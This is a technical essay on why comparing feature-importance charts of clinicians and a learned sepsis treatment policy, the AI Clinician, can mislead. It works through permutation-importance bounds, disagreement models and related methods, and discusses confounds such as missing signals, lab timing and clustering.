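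A high importance score doesn't imply that a feature predicts the action on its own. For example, a third policy might treat only patients who have exactly one of the two signs. Pressure scores 0.5 bits for this policy, more than its 0.41 for the learned policy. Yet pressure alone gives no information about whether the third policy will treat a patient, because it treats half of the patients with low pressure and half of those without.

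### Different targets with identical profiles

Different targets can also produce the same importance profile. Suppose one policy gives the drug to every patient another leaves untreated, and withholds it from everyone else. Shuffling a variable changes both policies' actions in the same cases, so their permutation scores are equal. Their impurity scores are equal too, because a group in which 30% of patients receive treatment is as mixed as one in which 70% do. Their SHAP values have the same sizes but opposite signs, and a bar chart of average sizes does not show the signs.

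No sensible treatment policy would be the exact opposite of medical practice, and such a policy would be easy to spot in a chart that showed the direction of each effect. Disagreement is harder to detect in a more realistic example. Suppose cautious clinicians treat only patients with both low blood pressure and high lactate, while the learned policy still treats patients with at least one of these signs. The clinicians treat a quarter of the patients and the policy treats three quarters, so they disagree about half of them.

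The permutation profile is (1/4, 1/4) for both. For the cautious clinicians, pressure matters only in patients with high lactate, who are again half of all patients. The idealised tree scores are also the same, about 0.41 bits for each variable.

Adding the direction of effects would not help here, because low pressure makes treatment more likely under both policies. Under both, the SHAP values of pressure are 1/8 for half of the patients with low pressure and 3/8 for the other half, and −1/8 and −3/8 in the same proportions for the patients without it. Even a plot with a separate point for every patient would therefore look the same. The policies differ in which patients have which value, and in the expected output before any variable is known, which is 1/4 for the clinicians and 3/4 for the policy. The two charts don't show that the policy treats three times as many patients as the clinicians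 do.

Different targets therefore permit different profiles but do not entail them.

### How far apart two profiles can be

Although disagreement does not guarantee a difference between profiles, it does limit how large the difference can be. The limit is easiest to derive for a score that leaves out the loss. Treat each policy as a fixed rule that gives one action for every state, and let I_j(f) be the probability that policy f changes its action when someone shuffles variable j:

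I_j(f) = P[f(X) ≠ f(X⁽ʲ⁾)]

Fisher and colleagues credit Datta and colleagues (2016) with a measure of this kind, which records how shuffling changes predictions, regardless of the effect on the loss. If a surrogate reproduces a policy perfectly, permutation importance with a right-or-wrong loss equals I_j, because the errors after shuffling are exactly the cases in which the action changed.

Take two policies, f and g, and one patient before and after shuffling. Suppose f changes its action and g does not. The two policies can't agree both before and after, because f would then have kept the same action as g. They must disagree about the real patient, the shuffled patient or both. The probability that f changes is therefore at most the probability that g changes plus the probability of a disagreement in at least one of the two versions. The same argument works with f and g exchanged, which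 gives

|I_j(f) − I_j(g)| ≤ d + d_j

where d is the policies' disagreement rate on real patients and d_j is their disagreement rate on patients with variable j shuffled. The argument holds for any number of possible actions. If two policies disagree about 3% of real patients and 3% of shuffled ones, no variable's I_j can differ between them by more than 0.06.

The limit can't be much tighter in general. For example, one policy might treat nobody, while another treats only patients with a marker present in 1% of cases. Shuffling the marker changes the second policy's action with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, just under the limit of 0.02.

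The bound is less useful when the policies disagree often. In the original example, they disagree on a quarter of the real patients and, since pressure and lactate are independent, a quarter of the shuffled ones. The bound is therefore 0.5, while the actual gap is 0.25 for each variable. With independent variables and a yes/no action, I_j can't exceed 0.5 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out.

A yes/no action allows a second bound. Replacing g with its opposite leaves I_j(g) unchanged and turns the disagreement rates into 1 − d and 1 − d_j, so the gap is also at most 2 − d − d_j. Two policies that disagree about 95% of both real and shuffled patients must therefore have profiles within 0.10 of each other, as must two policies that disagree about 5%. Large gaps are possible only at intermediate disagreement rates, so the size of a gap is a poor guide to how often two policies disagree.

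The bound implies that if I_j differs by 0.2 between two policies, their disagreement rates on real and shuffled patients add up to at least 0.2. But the policies may disagree only on shuffled patients, because shuffling correlated variables can create combinations that never occur in real ones. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) contains a related result for methods that remove variables and fill in other values. Two models that agree on all realistic inputs can receive different scores if the filled-in values are unrealistic.

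### Adding the surrogates' errors

The bars in published charts describe forests, which don't reproduce their policies perfectly. Burk and colleagues distinguish between a variable's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm refit on new samples, and to the underlying relationship between the inputs and the target. The two-classifier recipe measures the first, but the 2019 dispute was about the third, because both sides wanted to know what the policies themselves depend on.

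The reasoning behind the bound also shows how far the surrogate's importance score can be from the policy's. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with policy f on a share e of real patients and a share e_j of shuffled ones. Its permutation importance is its error rate after shuffling minus e. If it matched the policy on all shuffled patients, the error rate after shuffling would be I_j(f). Its disagreements with the policy on those patients can change that rate by at most e_j, so the score lies between I_j(f) − e − e_j and I_j(f) − e + e_j.

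With 94% fidelity on both real and shuffled patients, the score can equal I_j(f) or fall up to 0.12 below it. So the same variable's scores could differ by 0.12 between two such forests, even if I_j were the same for both policies. If the policies also disagreed on 3% of both real and shuffled patients, the difference could reach 0.18, with 0.12 of it due to the surrogates. These are worst cases, and the two forests may well make similar errors, which would cancel much of the difference.

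Calculating this range from the whole forest's fidelity can make it too narrow. Fisher and colleagues shuffle the inputs to a complete model, whereas the AI Clinician's scores, like traditional forest scores, are averages over single trees. The range therefore depends on the average tree's error rate, which is usually higher than the forest's. If a forest had 94% fidelity but its trees averaged 85% on both real and shuffled patients, the score could fall up to 0.30 below I_j(f).

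## Comparing two profiles is not the same as explaining disagreement

Subtracting one importance profile from another shows how much more a variable matters to one policy than to the other, but not how well that variable predicts which patients the policies would treat differently. To find that out, a researcher can train a *disagreement model*, a classifier that receives the same patient variables and predicts whether the two policies choose different actions.

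### Identical charts, different patients

Take again the cautious clinicians, who treat only patients with both low blood pressure and high lactate, and the learned policy, which treats patients with either sign:

| Low pressure | High lactate | Share of patients | Clinicians treat if both | Learned policy treats if either | Different actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1/4 | yes | yes | no |
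| yes | no | 1/4 | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | 1/4 | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | 1/4 | no | no | no |

Both policies have the permutation profile (1/4, 1/4), so the difference between their profiles is zero for each variable. Yet the policies select different actions for half of the patients.

A perfect disagreement model predicts that the actions differ when a patient has exactly one of the two signs. Shuffling pressure adds or removes one sign half of the time, and each such change makes the prediction wrong, so the error rises from 0 to 1/2. The same holds for lactate, so the disagreement model's profile is (1/2, 1/2).

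The two original charts match because each bar is an average, which hides which patients contribute to it. Patients with high lactate contribute to the clinicians' pressure score, while patients without high lactate contribute to the learned policy's.

For yes/no actions, a short formula connects the three profiles. Let I_j(f) and I_j(g) again be the probabilities that policies f and g change their actions when someone shuffles variable j, and let D stand for whether the policies disagree. If shuffling changes one policy's action and leaves the other's alone, agreement turns into disagreement or the reverse. If it changes both actions or neither, D stays the same. Therefore

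I_j(D) = I_j(f) + I_j(g) − 2 × P(both actions change)

The two charts supply the first two terms but not the last. To measure that, a researcher has to give both policies the same shuffled patients and count how often both actions change. Without it, the charts only limit the answer to a range:

|I_j(f) − I_j(g)| ≤ I_j(D) ≤ I_j(f) + I_j(g)

So if the surrogates are perfect, a gap between two bars shows that the variable helps to predict disagreement, at least if shuffled patients are counted too. Equal bars show very little. In the example, they are consistent with any score between 0 and 1/2 for pressure, and the true score is 1/2.

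With more than two possible actions, a feature can differ in importance between two profiles without helping to predict whether the policies disagree. For example, one policy might never give a vasopressor, while another always gives one, at a high dose if lactate is high and a low dose otherwise. If the surrogate classifiers predict dose level, lactate has no importance in the first policy's profile and high importance in the second's. But the policies disagree about every patient, so lactate can't predict whether they disagree.

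### Policy-X

The invented policy in the 2019 dispute, "policy-X", follows the clinicians when a patient's comorbidity index (a score for other illnesses) is low to moderate and withdraws treatment when it is high. Jeter and colleagues argued that the charts would show only the factors behind the comorbidity index, not why the remaining patients receive treatment. Komorowski and colleagues took the example as support for their method.

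Suppose half of the patients have low blood pressure and, independently, one in five has high comorbidity. The clinicians treat everyone with low blood pressure. Policy-X treats the same patients except those with high comorbidity, so the two policies disagree about 10% of all patients.

Shuffling pressure changes the clinicians' action in half of all patients. It changes policy-X's action only in half of the 80% without high comorbidity, which gives 0.40. Shuffling comorbidity changes a patient's value with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, but this changes policy-X's action only in the half of patients with low pressure, which gives 0.16.

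The results depend heavily on what the clinicians do. The last two rows of this table replace them with clinicians who also treat everyone with high comorbidity, whatever their blood pressure. Policy-X itself stays exactly the same:

| What the classifier predicts | Pressure | Comorbidity |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-X's action | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Action of clinicians who treat low pressure | 0.50 | 0 |
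| Where they disagree with policy-X | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Action of clinicians who treat low pressure or high comorbidity | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Where they disagree with policy-X | 0 | 0.32 |

Two separate forests work quite well with the original clinicians. Comorbidity appears only in policy-X's chart. Pressure has the longest bar in both charts, which correctly identifies the reason for treating the remaining patients. But the charts do not show that high comorbidity leads policy-X to withhold treatment.

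The disagreement model gives comorbidity the higher score. It also gives pressure some importance, because policy-X can only withdraw a treatment that the clinicians would have given. Policy-X and the clinicians don't disagree about patients with low to moderate comorbidity, so the model provides no information about the reasons for treatment in this group. The objection by Jeter and colleagues is therefore sound for a disagreement model but not for the two forests that Komorowski's team trained.

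Komorowski and colleagues also had a point, because their method would have exposed this version of policy-X. The gaps between the two profiles, 0.10 and 0.16, equal the disagreement model's scores in this example, but that need not hold in other cases. With the second group of clinicians, the two charts are identical and pressure has the longest bar in both, although comorbidity alone determines where the policies differ. A method that can miss this is unsuitable for finding the factors behind a discrepancy, which is the purpose Komorowski and colleagues accepted in their reply. They could have trained a disagreement model on the same records.

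Drawing separate profiles for patients with and without high comorbidity helps in some cases. For the original clinicians, pressure scores 0.50 under both policies when comorbidity is low to moderate. When comorbidity is high, it scores 0.50 for the clinicians and 0 for policy-X, so a reader can see that the policies differ for those patients. For the second set of clinicians, the separate profiles still match. Pressure scores 0 under both policies when comorbidity is high, because the clinicians treat everyone and policy-X treats nobody. Only the treatment rates, 100% and 0%, show the difference. A researcher would also have to know in advance to split on comorbidity.

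### Predicting where two classifiers disagree

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) turns the disagreement model into a general tool, DeltaXplainer, for comparing two yes/no classifiers. DeltaXplainer pools the classifiers' training cases, labels each case by whether the two predictions differ, and fits a decision tree to these labels. It then turns every branch that ends in "different" into a rule. Each rule describes a group of cases by ranges of the variables, so it includes the thresholds and combinations that a bar chart leaves out.

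To test DeltaXplainer, the team trained one random forest on the first part of a dataset and another on the whole dataset, with the second part altered. In an artificial loan dataset, they shifted the applicants' age, salary and education. DeltaXplainer returned four rules. Each combined a salary above about 170,000 with ranges of education and age, so the rules used exactly the three variables that the team had changed.

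How well this works depends on whether the disagreements lie close together. For a dataset on electricity prices, the team required every leaf of the tree to hold at least 1% of the cases and averaged the results over ten runs. After an abrupt shift in the data, seven or eight rules covered 82% of the disagreements. When the team added a little random noise instead, two rules covered only 25%. Shuffling values in the second part scattered the disagreements widely, and about 30 rules covered 51% of them. A tree with no size limit needed about 550 rules to cover the same share.

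In the test with random noise, the tree was 95% accurate, but it missed three quarters of the disagreements. The reported figures imply that the two forests disagreed in only about 5% of cases, so a tree that always predicted agreement would have been about as accurate.

A yes/no disagreement label also doesn't show which side chose to treat. In the four-case table from the 2019 reply, the patient only the doctors treated and the patient only the AI Clinician would have treated get the same label. A target with three classes (same action, only the doctors treat, only the AI Clinician treats) would distinguish them.

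### Comparing policies on typical cases

Rules can be hard to relate to real patients. Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, compared a replica of the AI Clinician with physicians on a handful of actual cases. They trained a neural network to predict the physicians' doses in MIMIC-III by comparing each patient's history with ten *prototypes*, which are histories of former patients selected during training. Each prediction uses only the two most similar prototypes. Doctors can look up a prototype's heart rate, blood pressure and treatment over time to judge what kind of patient it represents.

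The researchers then compared the probabilities of all 25 dose combinations under both policies for several prototypes. Prototype 7 is a relatively healthy patient. Physicians usually give such patients neither intravenous fluid nor vasopressor, while the AI Clinician suggests some fluid. For prototypes 6 and 9, the AI Clinician suggests a moderate amount of fluid with a low dose of vasopressor, a combination physicians never gave to patients like these.

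That last result is surprising, because the AI Clinician could choose only treatments that doctors had given more than five times in the same state. The 750 states and the prototypes probably group patients differently, so doctors gave the combination to other patients in the state who did not resemble the prototype. Two importance profiles could not have revealed that the combination had no precedent among similar patients, and neither could a plain disagreement model, which shows only whether two actions differ.

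Prototypes reduce fidelity. The network predicted the physicians' exact dose combination 57% of the time, compared with 62% for a random forest. The prototypes are also trained to represent how physicians treat patients, regardless of where the AI Clinician departs from them, so an uncommon type of disagreement may have no prototype near it.

### Building a policy whose difference is easy to describe

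All of these methods start with two finished policies. Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2023), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, instead constrained the new policy so that its difference from current practice would be simple. They describe the clinicians' policy with a logistic model, in which the log-odds of treatment are a weighted sum of the patient variables, with one coefficient b_k for each variable. The new policy has the same form with coefficients β_k, which a program chooses to maximise

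V(β) − λ × Σ |β_k − b_k|

V(β) is the estimated average reward under the new policy. The second term penalizes every departure from the clinicians' coefficients. A larger λ increases this penalty, so more coefficients stay at the clinicians' values, and a coefficient changes only if the change adds enough estimated reward to outweigh the penalty.

Subtracting the clinicians' log-odds from the new policy's gives exactly Σ (β_k − b_k) × s_k, where β_k and b_k are the new policy's and the clinicians' coefficients for variable k, and s_k is the patient's value for that variable. If only one coefficient has changed, only one term remains. This subtraction does explain the disagreement, because it compares the two decisions for the same patient before any averaging.

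One test of the method used data on about 4,700 intensive care patients with low blood pressure in MIMIC-III. The decision was whether to give a vasopressor during a 15-minute period, the reward was mean arterial pressure at the end of that period, and the state had nine variables, including heart rate, lactate and urine output. The aim was a policy that differed from the clinicians' in one coefficient, and the one that changed was for blood pressure. Clinicians were more likely to treat patients with lower pressure. In the new policy this coefficient was close to zero, so pressure hardly affected the decision within this group. The estimated average final pressure was 59.89 mm Hg, compared with 57.46 under the clinicians' policy.

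In 500 simulated datasets with nine variables, the method picked the variable most relevant to the reward 97% of the time, but it also picked each of the seven irrelevant ones in 10% to 12% of the datasets. The method requires that a weighted sum describe the clinicians' decisions well, which the team checked by comparing predicted with observed treatment rates.

A more recent approach restricts the new policy's actions rather than its coefficients. Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, first fits a readable model of what clinicians do in each patient state, then lets the new policy choose only among the most common treatments for that state. The AI Clinician recommended treatments without precedent for prototypes 6 and 9. Matsson's restriction prevents this, provided the model describes the clinicians well, but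 it also keeps the policy from recommending a good treatment that clinicians rarely use.

### Showing people where agents part ways

Outside medicine, researchers have compared agents by showing people short clips of their behaviour. The HIGHLIGHTS program summarises each agent separately, using the moments when its choice matters most, measured by the gap in Q between the best and second-best actions. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) points out that two good agents may well agree at these moments. Their summaries would then look alike even if the agents behaved differently in much of the game. Comparing two separate importance profiles has the same weakness.

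Their alternative, DISAGREEMENTS, runs one agent through the game and asks the other at every step what it would do. When the answers differ, the program lets the second agent continue on its own for a few steps, records where it ends up, and returns it to the point of disagreement. Afterwards the agents swap roles. Most pairs of agents disagree far too often for anyone to watch every case, so the program ranks the disagreements by

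|V(end state of the first agent) − V(end state of the second agent)|

where V adds up both agents' own estimates of a state's value, after rescaling. A disagreement ranks low if the agents soon reach equally good positions, for instance after overtaking a car on different sides. The viewer sees the five highest-ranking disagreements, with both agents on the screen at once.

In one study, 74 participants had to identify the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Those who watched the disagreements did significantly better for all three pairs of agents. Many people who saw separate summaries misjudged an expert that scored about twice as many points as its rivals, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

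In a second study, 45 participants watched agents driving on a motorway and had to say which agent showed a trait more strongly, such as keeping its distance. This study gives weaker evidence for disagreement summaries. Participants did significantly better with them for one pair of agents, but Amitai and Amir attribute most of that advantage to an unlucky choice of clips in the separate summaries. Participants were no more confident or satisfied with one method than with the other.

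This procedure needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. Hospital records contain only what happened after the doctors' choice, so researchers can list the states where a treatment policy disagrees with the doctors, but they can't replay a patient's stay under the treatment the policy chose.

Newer work compares agents both directly and through separate descriptions. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) derives rules separately from two kinds of Pac-Man agent, one of which recklessly ran into ghosts that were still dangerous. The reckless kind's rules mentioned ghosts as often as the other kind's did, but they rarely mentioned whether a ghost was scared and therefore safe to chase. The separate descriptions were informative, though the researchers had already noticed the behaviour by watching the games and knew what they wanted to explain.

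*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) measures both kinds of difference. It approximates each agent's policy with logical rules, then calculates a syntactic distance between how the rules are written and a semantic distance between the behaviour they describe. For two agents trained to cooperate in a simulated warehouse, the semantic distance fell clearly during training as they came to behave more alike, but the syntactic distance hardly fell. The reverse happens in the both-or-either example, where the descriptions match but the behaviour differs.

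### Which policy is right

Even a perfect account of where two policies differ does not show which is better for the patient. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) separates disagreements that reflect different preferences from those in which one agent is less capable. A disagreement counts as a matter of preference if both agents strongly favour their own action, value the current state about equally, and are about equally satisfied with the states they reach several steps later. For example, a cautious car may merge behind another vehicle and a fast one in front of it, both successfully.

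These criteria rely on the agents' own estimates of value, which can be wrong. In the state that Komorowski examined in detail, the AI Clinician strongly favoured high doses of both drugs because of how a single patient's record ended. The method would have counted this mistake as confidence. It also can't be applied directly to doctors, whose records contain actions but no estimates of value.

The doctors also differ among themselves. *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance* (Lim, Ji and colleagues, 2021) looks for types of patient whom different doctors treat differently. Its algorithm predicts the average decision for each patient and divides the doctors into those who treat more often than predicted and those who treat less often. It then searches for the patients among whom this division makes the most difference, and repeats both steps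 until the result is stable. If a learned policy departs from the average in such a group, it may just be choosing what some of the doctors choose. Lim and colleagues stress that their algorithm does not determine whether the variation is good or bad.

A difference between policies can be hard to explain even when it involves only one coefficient, as in the blood pressure policy of Weisenthal and colleagues. Treating patients with higher pressure as readily as those with lower pressure raised the estimated reward, but they suspect that the data may be misleading. Patients with sepsis might have lower pressure and respond less to vasopressors than patients who are bleeding, and the nine variables did not identify either group. The reward also counted only blood pressure, not survival or the harm that vasopressors can cause. They recommend that clinicians review any such policy, and that researchers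 collect the missing variables or reconsider the reward if the changed coefficient makes no clinical sense.

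## Recorded clinicians and a computed policy are different kinds of target

Anyone who has the AI Clinician's program can enter a real or invented patient and get the same recommendation every time for the same patient. The doctors' decisions exist only as past records, and nobody can ask those doctors what they would have done if the lactate had been lower. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) name three obstacles to modelling medical decisions from records: researchers cannot observe the patient's underlying condition, do not know how it develops under treatment, and cannot run live experiments. The two importance profiles can therefore differ even if doctors and the learned policy give the same weight to the same clinical signs.

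### Doctors vary

Suppose half of all patients have low blood pressure, and both the doctors and the policy treat low pressure with a vasopressor. The policy always follows this rule, while the doctors deviate from it at random in 20% of cases. As before, pressure has a permutation importance of 0.5 for the policy.

The doctors' forest does best by predicting treatment whenever pressure is low, which is wrong in 20% of cases. Shuffling flips this prediction for half of the patients, and a flipped prediction is wrong 80% of the time. The new error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the importance is only 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

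More generally, if doctors follow a rule f but deviate at random in a share ε of cases (less than half), and the forest learns the rule, variable j has a score of

(1 − 2ε) × I_j(f)

Every bar shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the variables does not change. The idealised tree importance shrinks much more in this example, from 1 bit to 1 − H(0.2) = 0.28 bits.

Doctors may also follow different rules, which can change the order. Suppose 60% of decisions come from doctors who treat only low pressure and 40% from doctors who treat low pressure or high lactate. The two signs are independent, and each is present in half of the patients. The forest's inputs don't include which doctor was on duty, so it predicts what the majority would do, which doesn't depend on lactate. The profile for pressure and lactate is (0.40, 0). If the shares are reversed, it becomes (0.25, 0.15). Moving a fifth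 of the decisions from one rule to the other raises lactate's share of the total importance from zero to more than a third.

Doctors' choices vary a great deal within the AI Clinician's states. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the system from its public code and examined a state that occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors' most common choice, a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor, occurred only 161 times. The policy always recommends 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor for this state, a choice doctors made six times. Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between patients whom the program had put in the same state.

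### Signs missing from the records

Doctors can see and talk to the patient, so they can act on information the database lacks. Suppose they give a vasopressor exactly when the skin looks mottled, a sign of poor circulation, and the database has no column for skin. If half of the patients have high lactate, and the skin is mottled in 80% of them and in 20% of the others, the forest will use lactate as a proxy. Its error is 0.2, and shuffling the lactate values raises the error to 0.5, so lactate gets an importance of 0.3 although no doctor considered it.

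These numbers exactly match those for doctors who follow a recorded sign but deviate at random in 20% of cases, because both scenarios produce the same table of lactate values and actions. No analysis of that table can show whether the doctors were inconsistent or consistently used a sign that nobody recorded.

The variables can leave out important information that doctors had. One patient whom Ji and colleagues examined was recovering from heart bypass surgery. Radiology notes mentioned signs of fluid in the lungs about 12 hours into her stay, and her doctors greatly reduced or stopped fluids and vasopressors and later used drugs to remove fluid. The policy recommended restarting both treatments at larger doses. The notes were in the database, but the policy's inputs were measurements such as vital signs, laboratory values and ventilator settings. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration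 under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), the doctors who treated the sepsis patients in this database probably also used information that it does not contain.

Comfort care is a particularly difficult case. Guidelines call for vasopressors to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or above, but doctors often stop them because they and the family have decided to let the patient die without further intervention. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) cites research in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%. Because the records don't label the goal of care, a forest may learn that very severe illness predicts less vasopressor, and its importance scores would then attribute to severity a decision about the purpose of treatment. The paper also warns that mean squared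 error, the usual measure of how closely a model imitates doctors, does not detect this problem.

The AI Clinician's team tried to remove such patients by excluding anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. This rule doesn't exclude patients whose doctors decided never to start vasopressors.

A computed policy has no unrecorded reasons, but if its forest receives fewer inputs than the policy does, variables can still gain importance as proxies for the missing inputs. This may explain part of some variables' importance in the AI Clinician's fluid chart, because the forest did not receive the current fluid dose.

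### Laboratory values that doctors did not have yet

The databases used to develop the AI Clinician record a laboratory result at the time the sample was taken, not when the doctor could read it. The developers acknowledged that the system therefore used some values before doctors could have had them.

Suppose doctors and the policy both withhold fluids when creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is above a threshold, as it is in half of the patients. The policy uses the current value, but doctors get each result one period late. If 90% of patients stay on the same side of the threshold from one period to the next, the current value predicts the doctors' actions with an error of 0.1. Its importance is then 0.4 for the doctors and 0.5 for the policy. If the previous period's creatinine were added to the inputs, it would predict the doctors' actions perfectly, and the current value would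 no longer be needed to predict them.

To check whether timing mattered, the team delayed the slow laboratory tests in the external test data by four hours. The policy's estimated value was 85.1 on a scale from −100 to +100, not significantly different from before. That is reassuring about the evaluation, but the variables that predict a policy's actions can change even if its average value stays the same.

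Four-hour averages can also hide the order of events. In the bypass patient's record, blood pressure rose after a dose of vasopressor, and Ji and colleagues note that the effect becomes apparent within half an hour. If a row pairs a period's average pressure with the drug given in that period, the average includes readings from after the drug took effect. The average for treated patients is then higher than their pressure was when the doctor decided to treat, which could make doctors seem less responsive to low pressure than they were.

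### Previous doses

A patient who is on a vasopressor now will often still be on one four hours later, so the previous dose can predict the next one very well. Suppose doctors leave treatment unchanged in 80% of periods. In the other 20%, they reassess and treat only if blood pressure is low. For simplicity, assume that low pressure and previous treatment are independent and that each applies to half of the patients.

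The best prediction is always that treatment will stay the same. It is wrong only when doctors reassess and pressure indicates a change, which happens in 10% of periods. Previous treatment gets an importance of 0.4 and pressure gets 0, although pressure is the only reason doctors start or stop the drug. If previous treatment is removed from the inputs, the forest relies on pressure, which gets an importance of 0.1. If the forest were trained to predict a learned policy that follows the same rule but reassesses every patient in every period, pressure would get an importance of 0.5.

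The doctors' chart that includes the previous dose describes what predicts treatment in the next period, while the one without it describes what distinguishes treated patients from untreated ones. Neither is wrong. Some researchers leave previous doses out for this reason, but a learned policy may use them.

For such decisions, Matsson uses one model to predict whether the treatment will change and another to predict which treatment the patient will switch to. This improved predictions of treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, where patients often stay on the same drug for a long time. A profile of the first model could show what prompts a change, but permutation importance with a right-or-wrong loss may fail. In the vasopressor example, the chance of a change never exceeds 20% for any combination of pressure and previous treatment, so the classifier would always predict "no change" and every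 variable would score zero. A loss based on predicted probabilities avoids this.

### A policy that receives only a cluster number

The AI Clinician's recommendation depends only on which of the 750 clusters a patient falls into, so two patients in the same cluster get the same recommendation, however much their lactate differs. Lactate, like every other variable, affects the recommendation only by helping determine the cluster.

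The team rescaled the variables in standard deviations, so a value of −2 is two standard deviations below average. For strongly skewed variables they took logarithms first, which makes a rise from 1 to 2 count as much as a rise from 4 to 8. The program then picks the centre with the smallest sum of squared differences from the patient's values. This invented example has two centres and six variables:

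| | Blood pressure | Each of five laboratory values | Squared distance from the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | −2 | +1 | |
| Centre A, vasopressor recommended | −2 | 0 | 5 × 1² = 5 |
| Centre B, no vasopressor recommended | 0 | +1 | 2² = 4 |

The patient's pressure is very low and matches centre A exactly. But centre B is closer because of the five laboratory values, so the program recommends no vasopressor, while a doctor who treats low pressure would give one. The clustering grouped similar patients without regard to which differences should affect treatment.

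The policy's chart therefore reflects both which variables separate the clusters and how the recommended doses differ between clusters. The algorithm learned only the dose differences from patients' outcomes. A long bar need not mean that the algorithm found the variable important for survival, and a short bar may mean that the clustering put patients with high and low values in the same clusters.

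A variable left out of the clustering can't directly influence the policy. The 2018 paper lists 48 clustering variables, but Ji and colleagues found that the public code uses 47 and omits the Elixhauser index, a score for a patient's other illnesses. If the published policy came from this code, any importance the index had for the policy's forest would come from its correlation with variables the policy does use. Doctors, by contrast, usually know about a patient's other illnesses and can take them into account.

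### Different treatment rates

In the external test data, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician would have given them 30% of the time. This difference alone can change the length of the importance bars, even if doctors and the policy both consider only blood pressure, with doctors treating the 17% of patients with the lowest pressure and the policy treating the lowest 30%.

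Forests often measure the mixing of labels by Gini impurity instead of entropy. For a yes/no target with a treatment rate of q, it is

2q(1 − q)

Gini impurity is the probability that two randomly chosen patients get different actions. It equals 2 × 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.28 for the doctors and 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42 for the policy. Impurity importance divides this amount among the variables, and the amount is about one and a half times as large in the policy's forest.

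Permutation importance also gives pressure scores of 0.28 and 0.42, because shuffling changes the action with probability 2q(1 − q). The scores differ even though the clinicians and the policy both use pressure alone and treat the patients with the lowest values. With independent variables and a perfect surrogate, no single variable can score above 2q(1 − q), so a policy that rarely treats can have only low scores.

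Rescaling the scores in each chart to add up to one would give pressure a score of 1 in both. This would correctly show that the doctors and the policy rely on the same variable, but hide that the policy treats almost twice as many patients. It would also hide the doctors' inconsistency in the earlier example, where the scores were 0.3 and 0.5. Readers need the treatment rates and each forest's accuracy next to the charts to notice such differences.

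### How predictable doctors are

Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested how well a neural network could predict doctors' hourly doses of fluids and vasopressors up to six hours ahead. They used records of 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and a database covering many American hospitals. The inputs included vital signs, laboratory values, other illnesses and previous treatments. The network predicted doses poorly overall, especially several hours ahead, and did markedly worse for fluids than for vasopressors.

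Park and colleagues suggest that vasopressor doses may be easier to predict than fluid doses because they are more often zero, or because the amount of fluid depends more on the individual doctor. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) adds that patients who got high fluid doses were in more varied conditions than those who got low doses. But the network tended to keep its fluid predictions within too narrow a range, so some of the error may come from the model. Predicting an exact dose is harder than predicting whether a patient will get any drug, which is all the AI Clinician's forests predicted.

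In another experiment, Park and colleagues used a network to predict how the severity of a patient's illness would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Adding the doses the patient would receive to the network's inputs barely improved its predictions. Doctors' doses varied, but the variation had little measurable effect on severity. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might detect an effect.

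If the effects of different doses are hard to measure, the learned policy may also depend heavily on chance. Its recommendations are repeatable once computed, but training on another sample of patients could produce different ones. Part of the difference between two charts may then come from which patients happened to be in the training data, rather than from a general disagreement between doctors and the algorithm.

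### Different models of the same doctors

A forest trained on doctors' actions is one possible model of their behaviour. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), which concerns children on a machine that supports the heart and lungs, uses a much simpler one. It groups similar patient states into clusters and counts how often doctors chose each action in each cluster. This model gives each action the same probability for every patient in a cluster, so its importance profile, like the AI Clinician's, would depend on the clustering.

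Other models also use the patient's history. Matsson and colleagues compared several ways of doing this for four conditions, including sepsis. Interpretable models that used the latest values and a few summaries of earlier ones predicted doctors' decisions about as well as opaque neural networks. A forest that receives only current values can't tell whether a patient's lactate is rising or falling, though a doctor may treat the two cases differently.

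Hüyük and colleagues go further and model what the doctor believes about the patient. Their method represents the belief as a probability for each possible condition and updates it after every test:

b_new(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) × T(s′ | s, a) × O(z | a, s′)

The sum runs over all conditions s. Here b(s) is the doctor's current belief that the patient has condition s, T is the probability the doctor gives to a change from s to s′ after action a, and O is the probability the doctor gives to result z if the patient has condition s′. T and O are the doctor's own estimates and may be wrong about the disease. The model assigns each action a typical belief, and the doctor is most likely to choose the action whose typical belief is closest to the current one. In this model, the same test result can change one decision and leave another unaffected, depending on what the doctor believed beforehand. A single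 importance score for the test averages over these cases.

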